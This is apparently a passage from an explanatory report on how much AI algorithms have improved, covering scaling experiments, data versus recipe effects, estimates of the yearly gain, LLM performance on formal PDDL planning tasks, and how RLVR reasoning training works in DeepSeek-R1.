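Scale dependence could explain the gap, because ablations on a tiny model miss any gain that appears only with more compute. To test this, the team trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million on the same web text. They subtracted the part of the error that no model can remove and fitted a power law to the rest. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so Transformers benefit more from each increase in compute. The gain of 7.9 applies to an easy performance target, and it rose to 29 at a harder target within the range of the experiments.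 A Transformer with four of its later improvements removed had an exponent of 0.089, so the benefit of those improvements hardly depends on scale.

The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of it for a larger model. Their rule multiplies parameters by about 5.4 and data by only about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in compute. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, and they trained a model called Chinchilla on that principle. Later studies traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models.

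Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the compute wasted by following Kaplan's old rule. It gives almost no waste at 10¹⁹ FLOP, a factor of 1.8 at 10²¹, and a factor of about 18 at 10²⁴, so a developer with little compute would have had little reason to look for the error. The formula can't be used to calculate how much compute developers wasted in practice, because nobody knows how many followed the rule.

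The team then combined all the gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023:

- 352 for replacing LSTMs with Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule
- 3.7 for correcting that rule
- 2.6 for all the other inventions in the total, including mixture-of-experts

Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360-fold, or roughly 2.1-fold a year. Because the gains multiply, the paper calculates each change's share on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the move to Transformers alone accounts for 72%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the inventions together might give only about a 20-fold gain.

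These figures come from the latest version of the paper, and the total has changed a lot between versions. It was 6,930 in Gundlach and colleagues' abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, and 21,400 for 2017 to 2025 in the version Forethought discusses. The share from scale-dependent changes has varied much less, and was close to 90% in the conference abstract.

### How far the extrapolation reaches

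The largest LSTM in these experiments used about 10¹⁷ FLOP. The reconstruction therefore extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in the slope makes a large difference to the result. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so that conclusion is more robust than the estimated total of 3,360.

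The LSTM curve might also understate how well LSTMs can scale. Researchers needed years to learn how to scale Transformers properly, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues admit that extensive tuning at every size might narrow the gap between the two. However, their models processed passages of only 128 tokens, which probably hides some of the Transformer's advantage on long texts.

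In their 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated that the Transformer was worth a factor of about 6.6 at 10²² FLOP, with an interval from 3.2 to 28. The experimental reconstruction gives 352 at nearly the same scale. In the 2024 formula, the Transformer can reduce the removable error only by a fixed percentage, 4.6% in the fit, which may explain part of the difference. If the true advantage grew with compute, much of that growth could appear in the fit as general progress over time.

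Byrnes's post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* interprets the 8-month halving time in roughly this way, as mostly an artifact of the method. A commenter doubted this because the 2024 dataset contains many models trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute, so the fit could in principle show if later models were no better than earlier ones of the same size. But the commenter conceded that compute and date rise together so closely in practice that the result is very noisy.

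### The case for data

Most of this work pays little attention to data. Ho and colleagues could not separate gains from better data from gains from better use of the same data, and Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets. Yet Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page counts data quality as part of what people call algorithmic progress.

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that data accounts for the larger part of the progress. According to Epoch AI's summary of his argument, developers used to train on raw web pages but now use heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want a model to do well. They also spend a great deal on this data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

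High spending on data shows that developers value it, but not how much compute it saves. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the savings with a crossover experiment like the one on SAT solvers. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public dataset and a public model recipe, meaning the architecture, optimizer and training settings. They trained models with old recipes on new data and with new recipes on old data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

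Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But the gains in compute do not multiply. If they did, the newest recipe with the newest data would be about 44 times as efficient as the oldest pair, whereas the reported joint gain of 1.57 times a year comes to only about 15 times over the six years. The ablations show the same kind of shortfall, between 21.7 and 7.9.

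The result may not hold for large models. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little capacity, so a developer has to choose its training text carefully, while a large one can absorb mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to be trained on the same text many times. Forethought cites a study which found that with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. Tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP may also understate the benefit of new recipes, because much of their purpose is to keep far larger training runs from failing.

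The answer also depends on the test. Better training data has only a small effect on how well a model predicts a fixed collection of Wikipedia text, but it can greatly improve how well the model answers exam questions. The Transformer can therefore account for most of the gains in text prediction even if most of the gains on benchmarks come from better data.

### Byrnes's five categories

Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five categories and quantifies only some of them. The first is improvements to the core learning algorithm, which include the Transformer and later gains that since 2018 probably total less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. Techniques for long context windows seem very important, but he doesn't know how to measure them. Optimizations for particular hardware take a lot of work, and their possible gains are limited. Better data includes text by paid experts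 and the outputs of stronger models. The last category is changes that he thinks "efficiency" doesn't describe well, such as training on human preferences, long reasoning, and the use of images and tools.

He checked this picture against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, which is roughly 600 times less after seven years. Byrnes suggests this split:

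| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimizations for the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better data | 8 |

The factors multiply to 600, but that is weak support for this split because he chose them to fit, and many other splits would fit just as well. He calls the exercise a quick sanity check. The total saving is more informative. Excluding cheaper hardware, costs fell by a factor of about 100 in seven years, or 1.9 per year, and that includes gains from data.

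A commenter objected that the ablations behind the low estimate for algorithms covered only six inventions, while recent Chinese models use more than a dozen others. One of these, an optimizer called Muon, is worth about a factor of two by itself. Someone replying on behalf of the ablation study agreed that such inventions matter but said the study stops in 2023. Byrnes then raised his estimate of the gain from core algorithms since 2018 from a factor of 3–5 to a factor of about 10.

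The same commenter offered Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, as evidence of hidden algorithmic skill. Gopher matched two public model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about ten times less compute, although its paper describes no algorithm that would obviously explain this. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training data had 20 times as much text from books. Secret methods could also explain the result, and the comparison isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

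Another commenter questioned the boundary between data and algorithms. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned entirely from games against itself. Those games were data, but an algorithm produced them, and most people would call the program an algorithmic advance. Synthetic text for language models raises the same problem, so the dispute over data is partly about definitions.

### Estimates from inside and outside the companies

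In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei gives a higher figure than Byrnes. He cites a 2020 paper by his team that put algorithmic progress at a factor of 1.68 a year, and guesses that the rate has since risen to about 4. He writes that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes finds ones of about 2, and occasionally finds ones of about 10. He treats reinforcement learning for long reasoning separately, as a change in what developers scale up.

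Byrnes finds this hard to believe. By his reading, it implies a gain of at least 3,000 times in the seven years that Amodei had worked on Transformers. That is far more than the known inventions can explain, so he suspects double counting. Some commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the average. Over seven years, a rate of 4 times a year would give a gain of about 16,000 times, while 1.68 times a year would give only 38. Amodei has seen internal results that outsiders have not, but he published no calculation. He also used the figure to argue that the low training cost of DeepSeek, a Chinese rival, was not unusual.

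Anson Ho, the 2024 paper's lead author, raised his estimate of algorithmic progress in a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI. His personal best guess is now a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 estimate, it covers post-training. He says the number might change from day to day.

One reason for the increase is that newer studies measure performance by benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single scale to compare models that had never been tested on the same benchmark. They assume that a model's score is an S-shaped function of the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI lists their main result as a sixfold gain per year, while other methods in the paper gave tenfold and twentyfold gains.

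A single model can easily distort estimates of this kind. GPT-5 came out about a month after a rival, Grok 4, and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 240 million times.

Ho points out that even a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and scale-dependent inventions both help explain this, but isn't sure they account for all of it. Models also kept improving in 2025 although training compute grew little, which is easier to explain by better data than by inventions that need more compute.

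| Estimate | Gain per year | How the estimate measures performance |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 | Ten easy benchmarks, small models |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Prediction of web text, extrapolated from small models |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3 | Prediction of standard texts |
| Amodei | About 4 | Cost of a given capability (a guess) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | Combined scale from 38 benchmarks |
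| Epoch AI (Ho's own view) | About 10 | General capability, including post-training (a guess) |

These figures differ partly because they measure different things. The estimates based on text prediction mostly leave out post-training, and the two lowest rely on small models, which don't show many of the gains that appear in larger ones. Any single quoted rate therefore depends on the choice of measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study.

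Ho's estimate of 10 is plausible if it covers everything that lets a developer reach a given benchmark score with less training compute, but it is much too high for new learning algorithms alone. For those, the experiments support a figure closer to Byrnes's 30% a year since 2018. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude, and finds that this is the largest uncertainty in forecasting whether AI research could accelerate itself.

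### Why these figures say little about planning

Pretraining loss is an average over all the tokens in a text. Most tokens can be predicted from grammar, facts and the last few sentences, and very few require the model to work out a sequence of actions. The average could therefore stay almost unchanged when planning improves greatly, or fall substantially because of better spelling and general knowledge alone.

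Small errors also affect success on long tasks much more than they affect the average. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 99% to 99.9% then raises the share of such tasks it finishes from 37% to 90%.

The experiments could not have detected planning. The largest Transformer in the scaling runs had 29 million parameters and read 128 tokens at a time, and the ten benchmarks in the data experiment mostly ask for one choice from a short list. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which Forethought thinks has probably caused the largest single leap in AI performance of recent years. Nobody has measured how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with scale. Forethought explains that this would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after many other training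 stages and probably helps most on unfamiliar problems, for which no agreed test exists. The gain may well depend on scale, since a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before its successes can be rewarded.

Benchmark scores are somewhat more closely related to planning. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their scale, which combines these scores, predicts a model's time horizon fairly well (R² = 0.85). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Models with higher scores therefore tend to complete longer tasks, but the correlation doesn't show which of their improvements are responsible.

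Tadepalli cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to algorithms and the rest to compute. Tadepalli treats any algorithmic share from 31% to 71% as possible. The time horizon is a much more relevant measure here than perplexity, but the tasks are mostly software and research work, so a longer horizon could reflect better programming, fewer slips or better recovery from mistakes as well as better planning.

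## How much better have AI systems become at planning?

Software projects test programming skill and planning together. Formal planning tasks come closer to testing planning alone, and a short program can check every answer. In 2023, language models failed at even simple tasks of this kind. The best models have since solved slightly more tasks in a hard set than the best classical planner, a program that finds plans by systematic search.

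### How a formal planning task works

Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One file describes the *domain*, meaning the kinds of facts that can be true and the actions that change them. A second file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal.

Suppose a truck is in Stockholm, a package is in Oslo, and the goal is to have the package in London. The domain has three actions (drive, load and unload), and this plan works:

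| Step | Action | What must be true first | What becomes true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drive from Stockholm to Oslo | Truck in Stockholm | Truck in Oslo |
| 2 | Load the package in Oslo | Truck and package in Oslo | Package in truck |
| 3 | Drive from Oslo to London | Truck in Oslo | Truck in London |
| 4 | Unload the package in London | Truck in London, package in truck | Package in London |

VAL, a standard program for checking plans, keeps a list of the facts that are currently true. At each step, it rejects the whole plan if a fact the step requires is missing from the list, and otherwise updates the list. After the last step, it checks whether the goal has been met. If the plan left out step 1, VAL would reject it at the loading step, because the truck would still be in Stockholm.

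Finding a plan is much harder than checking one. With one truck and three cities, each package can be in any city or in the truck, so *p* packages allow 3 × 4^*p* states. One package gives 12 states, ten give about 3 million and twenty give about 3 trillion. A classical planner can't visit them all, so it decides where to search next using a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far each state is from the goal. The names in the files don't affect the search, so the planner would find the same plan if somebody renamed "drive" to "xq7".

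### The early failures

In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested language models on tasks such as Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) recounts that the models rarely produced valid plans, and did much worse when the researchers disguised the names. The researchers concluded that the models relied more on associations between words than on reasoning.

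Follow-up studies were no more encouraging, according to the review in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026). Asking a model to reason step by step helped in Blocksworld only if the prompt closely fitted the problem. Models that criticised their own plans made them worse, but an external checker improved them. In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models can't plan by themselves but can help a system that checks their work. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better than its predecessors but remained unreliable on larger or disguised tasks.

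*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 on 93 problems from old planning competitions. The best two, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its thinking mode on, each solved 63%. The problems had been public for more than a decade, so the models may have solved some of them from memory.

### A test with 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, used harder and newer tasks. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with up to 477 blocks to rearrange or 470 lift passengers to deliver. Each model received the two PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes, and worked examples from two other domains. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not write and run a search program. VAL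 checked the plans.

The first version of the study compared three language models with LAMA, a strong classical planner. A later version, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, covers more models. The table combines results from both.

| System | Tasks solved out of 360 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 |
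| LAMA (first search only) | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 |
| Best classical planner | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 |

Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 exaggerates the speed of progress. The tested versions date from April and August 2025, so the tenfold improvement appears to have taken four months, but GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and OpenAI had already released one, o1, in 2024. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.1 Pro is fairer because both are reasoning models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is small for a test with one attempt per task.

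GPT-5 and LAMA solved almost the same number of tasks in total but did well in different domains. GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA across two domains and 49 fewer across five others. Its largest lead was in Spanner, where it solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate, collecting single-use spanners to tighten the nuts there. A planner that leaves a spanner behind may waste a lot of time searching states from which it can no longer succeed. The simple rule of picking up every spanner on the way avoids this problem. LAMA's largest lead was in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide up sampling, photography and data transmission. LAMA solved 34 of those tasks and GPT-5 solved 14.

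### Replacing every name with a random string

Corrêa and colleagues then replaced the name of every action, object and kind of fact with a random string. LAMA's score stayed the same, but GPT-5's fell from 205 tasks to 152, DeepSeek R1's from 157 to 93, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's only from 155 to 146. The models therefore still used the names, but Corrêa and colleagues describe the losses as less severe than those of earlier models.

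Gemini's small loss is hard to interpret. It solved more Blocksworld tasks with random names than with real ones (28 against 21), but far fewer lift tasks (9 against 23). Chance may explain some of this. Gemini also wrote much longer reasoning when the names were random, so renaming changed the amount of inference compute as well as the information in the names. The loss might have been larger with a fixed limit on reasoning. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) limited output to 2,048 tokens. In its Blocksworld test, success fell from 67.5% to 40% as more of the facts were renamed.

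Random names also leave a domain's structure intact, and Corrêa and colleagues found evidence that a model recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. A model that recognises Blocksworld can apply whatever its training text contained about solving it. Generating new tasks makes memorised answers unlikely but can't rule out memorised methods, and random names rule those out only if the model fails to recognise the domain.

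Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, rewriting it as a puzzle about moving nodes in an abstract graph, with no blocks, stacks or table. Gemini 3 Pro still solved large instances. It began to fail occasionally at about 90 target blocks in the graph version and consistently after 150, while in ordinary Blocksworld it found optimal plans for more than 100 target blocks. Success on the graph version is better evidence that the model can work from the rules than success with random names. But the test covers only one kind of puzzle, and the team's claim of near-perfect optimality is hard to reconcile with its finding that only 21% of the ordinary instances received an optimal plan.

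Misleading names can be even harder for models than random strings. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2026), a small language model learned to invent such names through reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the target model's plan failed. These names could reduce the success of strong reasoning models by more than 70%, even on fairly easy tasks. This shows that the models have trouble ignoring what a word usually means, which is a weakness of inhibitory control. It doesn't show that they cannot plan, since people would also make mistakes if "load" meant "unload".

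### Long plans and their cost

The language models in the first version of Corrêa and colleagues' study produced several valid plans with more than 500 steps. To finish a 500-step plan half the time, a model can make only about one mistake in 720 steps, if mistakes are independent. (Bohnet and colleagues credit these models with plans of up to 1,194 steps, but in the original table that figure is the length of LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan.)

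A puzzle that takes many steps to solve can still be easy. In most of Bohnet and colleagues' puzzles, each target block is in a different stack, so a model can dig out one block after another, moving whatever is on top to the table, without ever comparing alternatives. Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the optimal plan, however long the plan was. One would expect this constant rate from a model that follows a procedure and keeps careful track of the state. A wide search would probably need more tokens per step as the puzzles grew. When each stack contained two target blocks, which breaks the simple procedure, the model solved about as many instances, but its plans were 25–35% longer than necessary.

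Language models also need far more computing power than classical planners. LAMA ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and a limit of 30 minutes per task. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs an estimated 1,000 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips. The GPT-5 experiments cost about $100, or 14 cents per task if that total covers both the tasks with real names and those with random names. Corrêa and colleagues judge language models to be orders of magnitude less efficient than specialised planners, so the models have caught up in tasks solved only if the comparison ignores computing power.

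### What caused the improvement?

Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement to training for reasoning. That is plausible, but GPT-5 may differ from GPT-4.1 in at least four relevant ways, and they did not vary any of them separately.

| Possible cause | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Training for reasoning | Take one base model with and without this training, and allow both the same amount of reasoning |
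| Longer reasoning | Run one finished model with different limits on its reasoning |
| A larger model | Train several sizes on the same data by the same method, and fix the limit on reasoning |
| Planning problems in the training data | Compare familiar domains with newly invented ones, or train again without the planning problems |

Outsiders can vary the reasoning limit of many commercial models and invent new domains, but only the developer can retrain GPT-5 without one of its ingredients.

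Every model was instructed to provide only the plan, which limits what the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 can show. A reasoning model can work through the problem before it answers, but GPT-4.1 had to start with the first action if it followed the instruction. Its 20 solved tasks are therefore the result of a model with no reasoning training and almost no room to reason. We don't know how many it would have solved if the prompt had allowed it to write out its reasoning first.

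Some experiments vary the amount of reasoning within one model. On a set of mazes in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.4 solved 12 with reasoning off, 85 at the low setting and 91 at medium. GPT-5.5 solved 15, 92 and 96 at the same settings. Each model's parameters and training data stayed the same, so the gains came from inference compute. But inference compute can't have been sufficient by itself, because Claude models solved between 2 and 6 mazes with or without reasoning.

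The effect was smaller in Goebel and Zips's test. Claude Sonnet 3.7 solved 54 of the 93 problems with thinking off and 59 with thinking on, which took about four times as long. Goebel and Zips prompted every model to outline its strategy and justify each action, so Claude did some reasoning even with thinking off, which may have narrowed the gap.

More text doesn't help every model, either. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tried elaborate prompts that made four models draft, criticise or branch out their plans. These prompts used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and brought no clear gain, and the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. The simplest explanation for all these results is that long reasoning mainly helps models that have learned to use it. In that case, much of GPT-5's improvement is a joint effect of training and extra inference compute, like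 that of Knuth's preprocessor and the faster computer, and no experiment could attribute it to either one alone.

The best evidence on model size comes from Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They asked open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about parts of the planning process, varying model size and the amount of reasoning. Two underlying abilities explained the answers better than one. The first is working out which actions are possible now and what they would change. The second is working out what could ever become true, and what must be true at some point in every successful plan, such as the package being in the truck in the delivery example.

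In their statistical model, the probability of a correct answer is the product of two terms:

p = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are a model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulty for each ability, and σ turns any number into a probability. If the two terms are 0.9 and 0.3, the model answers correctly 27% of the time, and raising the first to 0.99 increases that to only about 30%. Larger models and longer reasoning both improved the first ability, while the second hardly changed. Size therefore probably contributed to the gains, but mainly in the first ability. The largest of these models is small by commercial standards, so the second ability may still improve with scale.

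Training data is the hardest explanation for outsiders to rule out. Programs that generate tasks in the competition domains are public, and a checker can mark unlimited practice plans automatically, so a developer could easily train on such tasks. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 examples from ten domains, six of which Corrêa and colleagues also used. The model then solved 82.9% of new tasks in those ten domains and none in two others. Further training with rewards from VAL didn't help it in the unfamiliar domains. A small model may generalise much worse than GPT-5, but the experiment shows that a model can score highly on new tasks in familiar domains without general planning ability.

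GPT-4.1 apparently understood the domains well enough to write useful programs about them, but couldn't carry out the planning itself. Corrêa's *leaderboard* ranks models by how well they write heuristics, which a conventional search program then uses to find the plans. On 720 tasks from the same eight domains, GPT-4.1's heuristics solved 327 and GPT-5's solved 450, a much smaller gap than the 20 against 205 when the models planned directly. The gap may also be smaller because much of the success comes from the search program. FF, a standard planner that uses no language model, solves 295 of these tasks.

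The same leaderboard allows a rough test of reasoning training, because DeepSeek built V3 and R1 on the same base model and gave R1 much more of this training. V3's heuristics solved 343 tasks and R1's solved 373. R1 did better in Blocksworld (66 against 45) and much worse in Childsnack, a domain about serving sandwiches (22 against 55). An equivalent comparison for direct planning would be better evidence of what caused GPT-5's large improvement.

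No end-to-end test of the models released since mid-2026 seems to have appeared. The closest result is in *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026), where GPT-5.6 Sol wrote heuristics for finding the shortest possible plan. A heuristic must never overestimate the number of steps remaining if it is to guarantee the shortest plan, so the model also had to supply a computer-checked proof of this. For the lift domain, its heuristic counted two actions for each waiting passenger, one for each passenger on board, and one for each floor the lift still had to visit. With these heuristics, the search program solved 281 of 900 competition tasks, compared with 221 for Scorpion, a leading planner that also guarantees the shortest plan.

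Pereira and colleagues also invented three domains and kept them private until the experiment was over. With GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis, the search program solved 67 of 270 tasks in these domains, against 51 for Scorpion, so the model can analyse a domain that was not in its training data. It had about 70 minutes and 20 practice tasks per domain, and the search program still did the planning. Giving the 270 tasks directly to a language model would test the training-data explanation more cleanly than any published experiment has. But the team intends to release the domains, which may then end up in training data.

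## Were reasoning models a new idea or a new way to use computing power?

OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released a model that did about as well in mathematics, and it published its training method. Researchers already knew almost every part of that method. The resulting models also use many times more compute per answer, so it isn't obvious how much of the gain came from a new idea.

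### How checkable answers train a model to reason

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It needs questions whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe its simplest form, which produced a model called R1-Zero. They began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model fresh from pretraining, and updated its parameters 10,400 times. Each update used 32 questions and went as follows:

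1. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each question. The prompt tells it to reason first and then answer, but not how to reason.
2. A program scores each attempt. A mathematics answer must match the known result, and computer code must pass a set of tests. Attempts also earn credit for keeping the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.
3. The program compares each attempt with the others at the same question.
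4. The training software makes the tokens in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

The comparison in step 3 uses this formula:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

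Nobody scores the reasoning itself, but attempts that include a check or a second approach presumably succeed more often, so training makes both more common. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised that to 86.7%.

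More compute also helped during training. At update 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and the model's accuracy and the length of its attempts both jumped. The word "wait" also became much more common after about update 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as the model discovering a new way to reflect, but the higher limit may explain part of the increase.

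R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make the released model, R1, the team added training on readable examples, a reward for keeping to one language, about 800,000 further examples and a second round of reinforcement learning. These stages made the model much better at following instructions, but its AIME score was 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's, so almost all of the gain in mathematics came from the simple procedure used to train R1-Zero.

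### Which part was new?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues found that language models solve more problems when the prompt contains examples worked out in steps. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This technique, chain-of-thought prompting, already used extra inference compute for reasoning, as did taking a majority vote among many answers.

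Training models on their own solutions also came earlier. In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out solutions, kept those that reached the right answer, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. RLVR differs mainly because it also learns from the failed solutions. The reinforcement-learning algorithm wasn't new either, and the choice of algorithm seems to matter little. In a test on a smaller model, Guo and colleagues found that a 2017 algorithm nearly matched theirs after careful tuning.

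Game-playing programs had combined these elements years before. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, and its reward was based on who won, which a program can check. It searched through possible moves for about 0.4 seconds per move in training and about a minute in tournament conditions, according to James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026). However, AlphaGo Zero needed a separate search program, whereas a reasoning model tries out alternatives within its own text.

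The novelty was mostly the finding that training a strong general model at scale with a reward for its final answer was enough to produce long and useful reasoning. DeepSeek's version did not use human-written reasoning, a learned judge of each step or a search tree, and it was not obvious beforehand that all three could be left out.

The method probably would not have worked on a much weaker model. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but at 0.1% the chance is under 2%, so training gets almost no signal. The starting ability comes from pretraining, and so from compute and data. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their pretraining data contained a lot of written-out reasoning, as well as answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web.

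### The gain as a multiple of compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, expresses the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark score, using scores from OpenAI's earlier GPT models. They then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute would match o1's score, and divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor.

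On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was about 9. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for other pairs of models and for two mathematics benchmarks, the hardest level of MATH and a mock version of AIME. The results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, and varied a lot by benchmark. One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a gain four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

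Reasoning training made almost no difference on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's collection, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken and another on creative writing. Scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers. Such tasks tend to be overrepresented in benchmarks, so the average gain probably overstates how much the training helps elsewhere.

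Ho and Berg credit the gain to an algorithmic innovation because the reasoning models probably used less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. They suggest that this gain may exceed the gain from the Transformer, at least on these benchmarks. A tenfold gain exceeds the 2024 estimate for the Transformer, but not the much larger estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

There are good reasons to treat the factor of 10 as very rough:

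- The curve ignores improvements in pretraining methods, so it makes extra compute look more useful than it was. This may make the gain too small.
- The data are few, and models may have seen some of the questions in training.
- Outsiders don't know which model each reasoning model started from.
- Reasoning models write much more, so the figure includes the effect of extra inference compute.

To address the last problem, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. They assumed that 3.7 was essentially 3.5 with reasoning training. On that assumption, the improvement with thinking off came from the training, and the further improvement with thinking on came from the longer reasoning. Each accounted for about half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold total gain would be about 3.2-fold from training multiplied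 by 3.2-fold from longer reasoning.

But even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, so some of the half that Ho and Berg assigned to training also comes from inference compute.

### The gain at a fixed number of tokens

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University who studies AI scaling, used the same data to correct for this. He plotted each version's score against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic scale. The versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell roughly on a straight line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lay a little below it. The vertical distance between 3.5 and the line is how much training raised the score for the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers.

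| Benchmark | Gain at the same number of tokens (percentage points) | Gain from more tokens (percentage points) | Share from more tokens |
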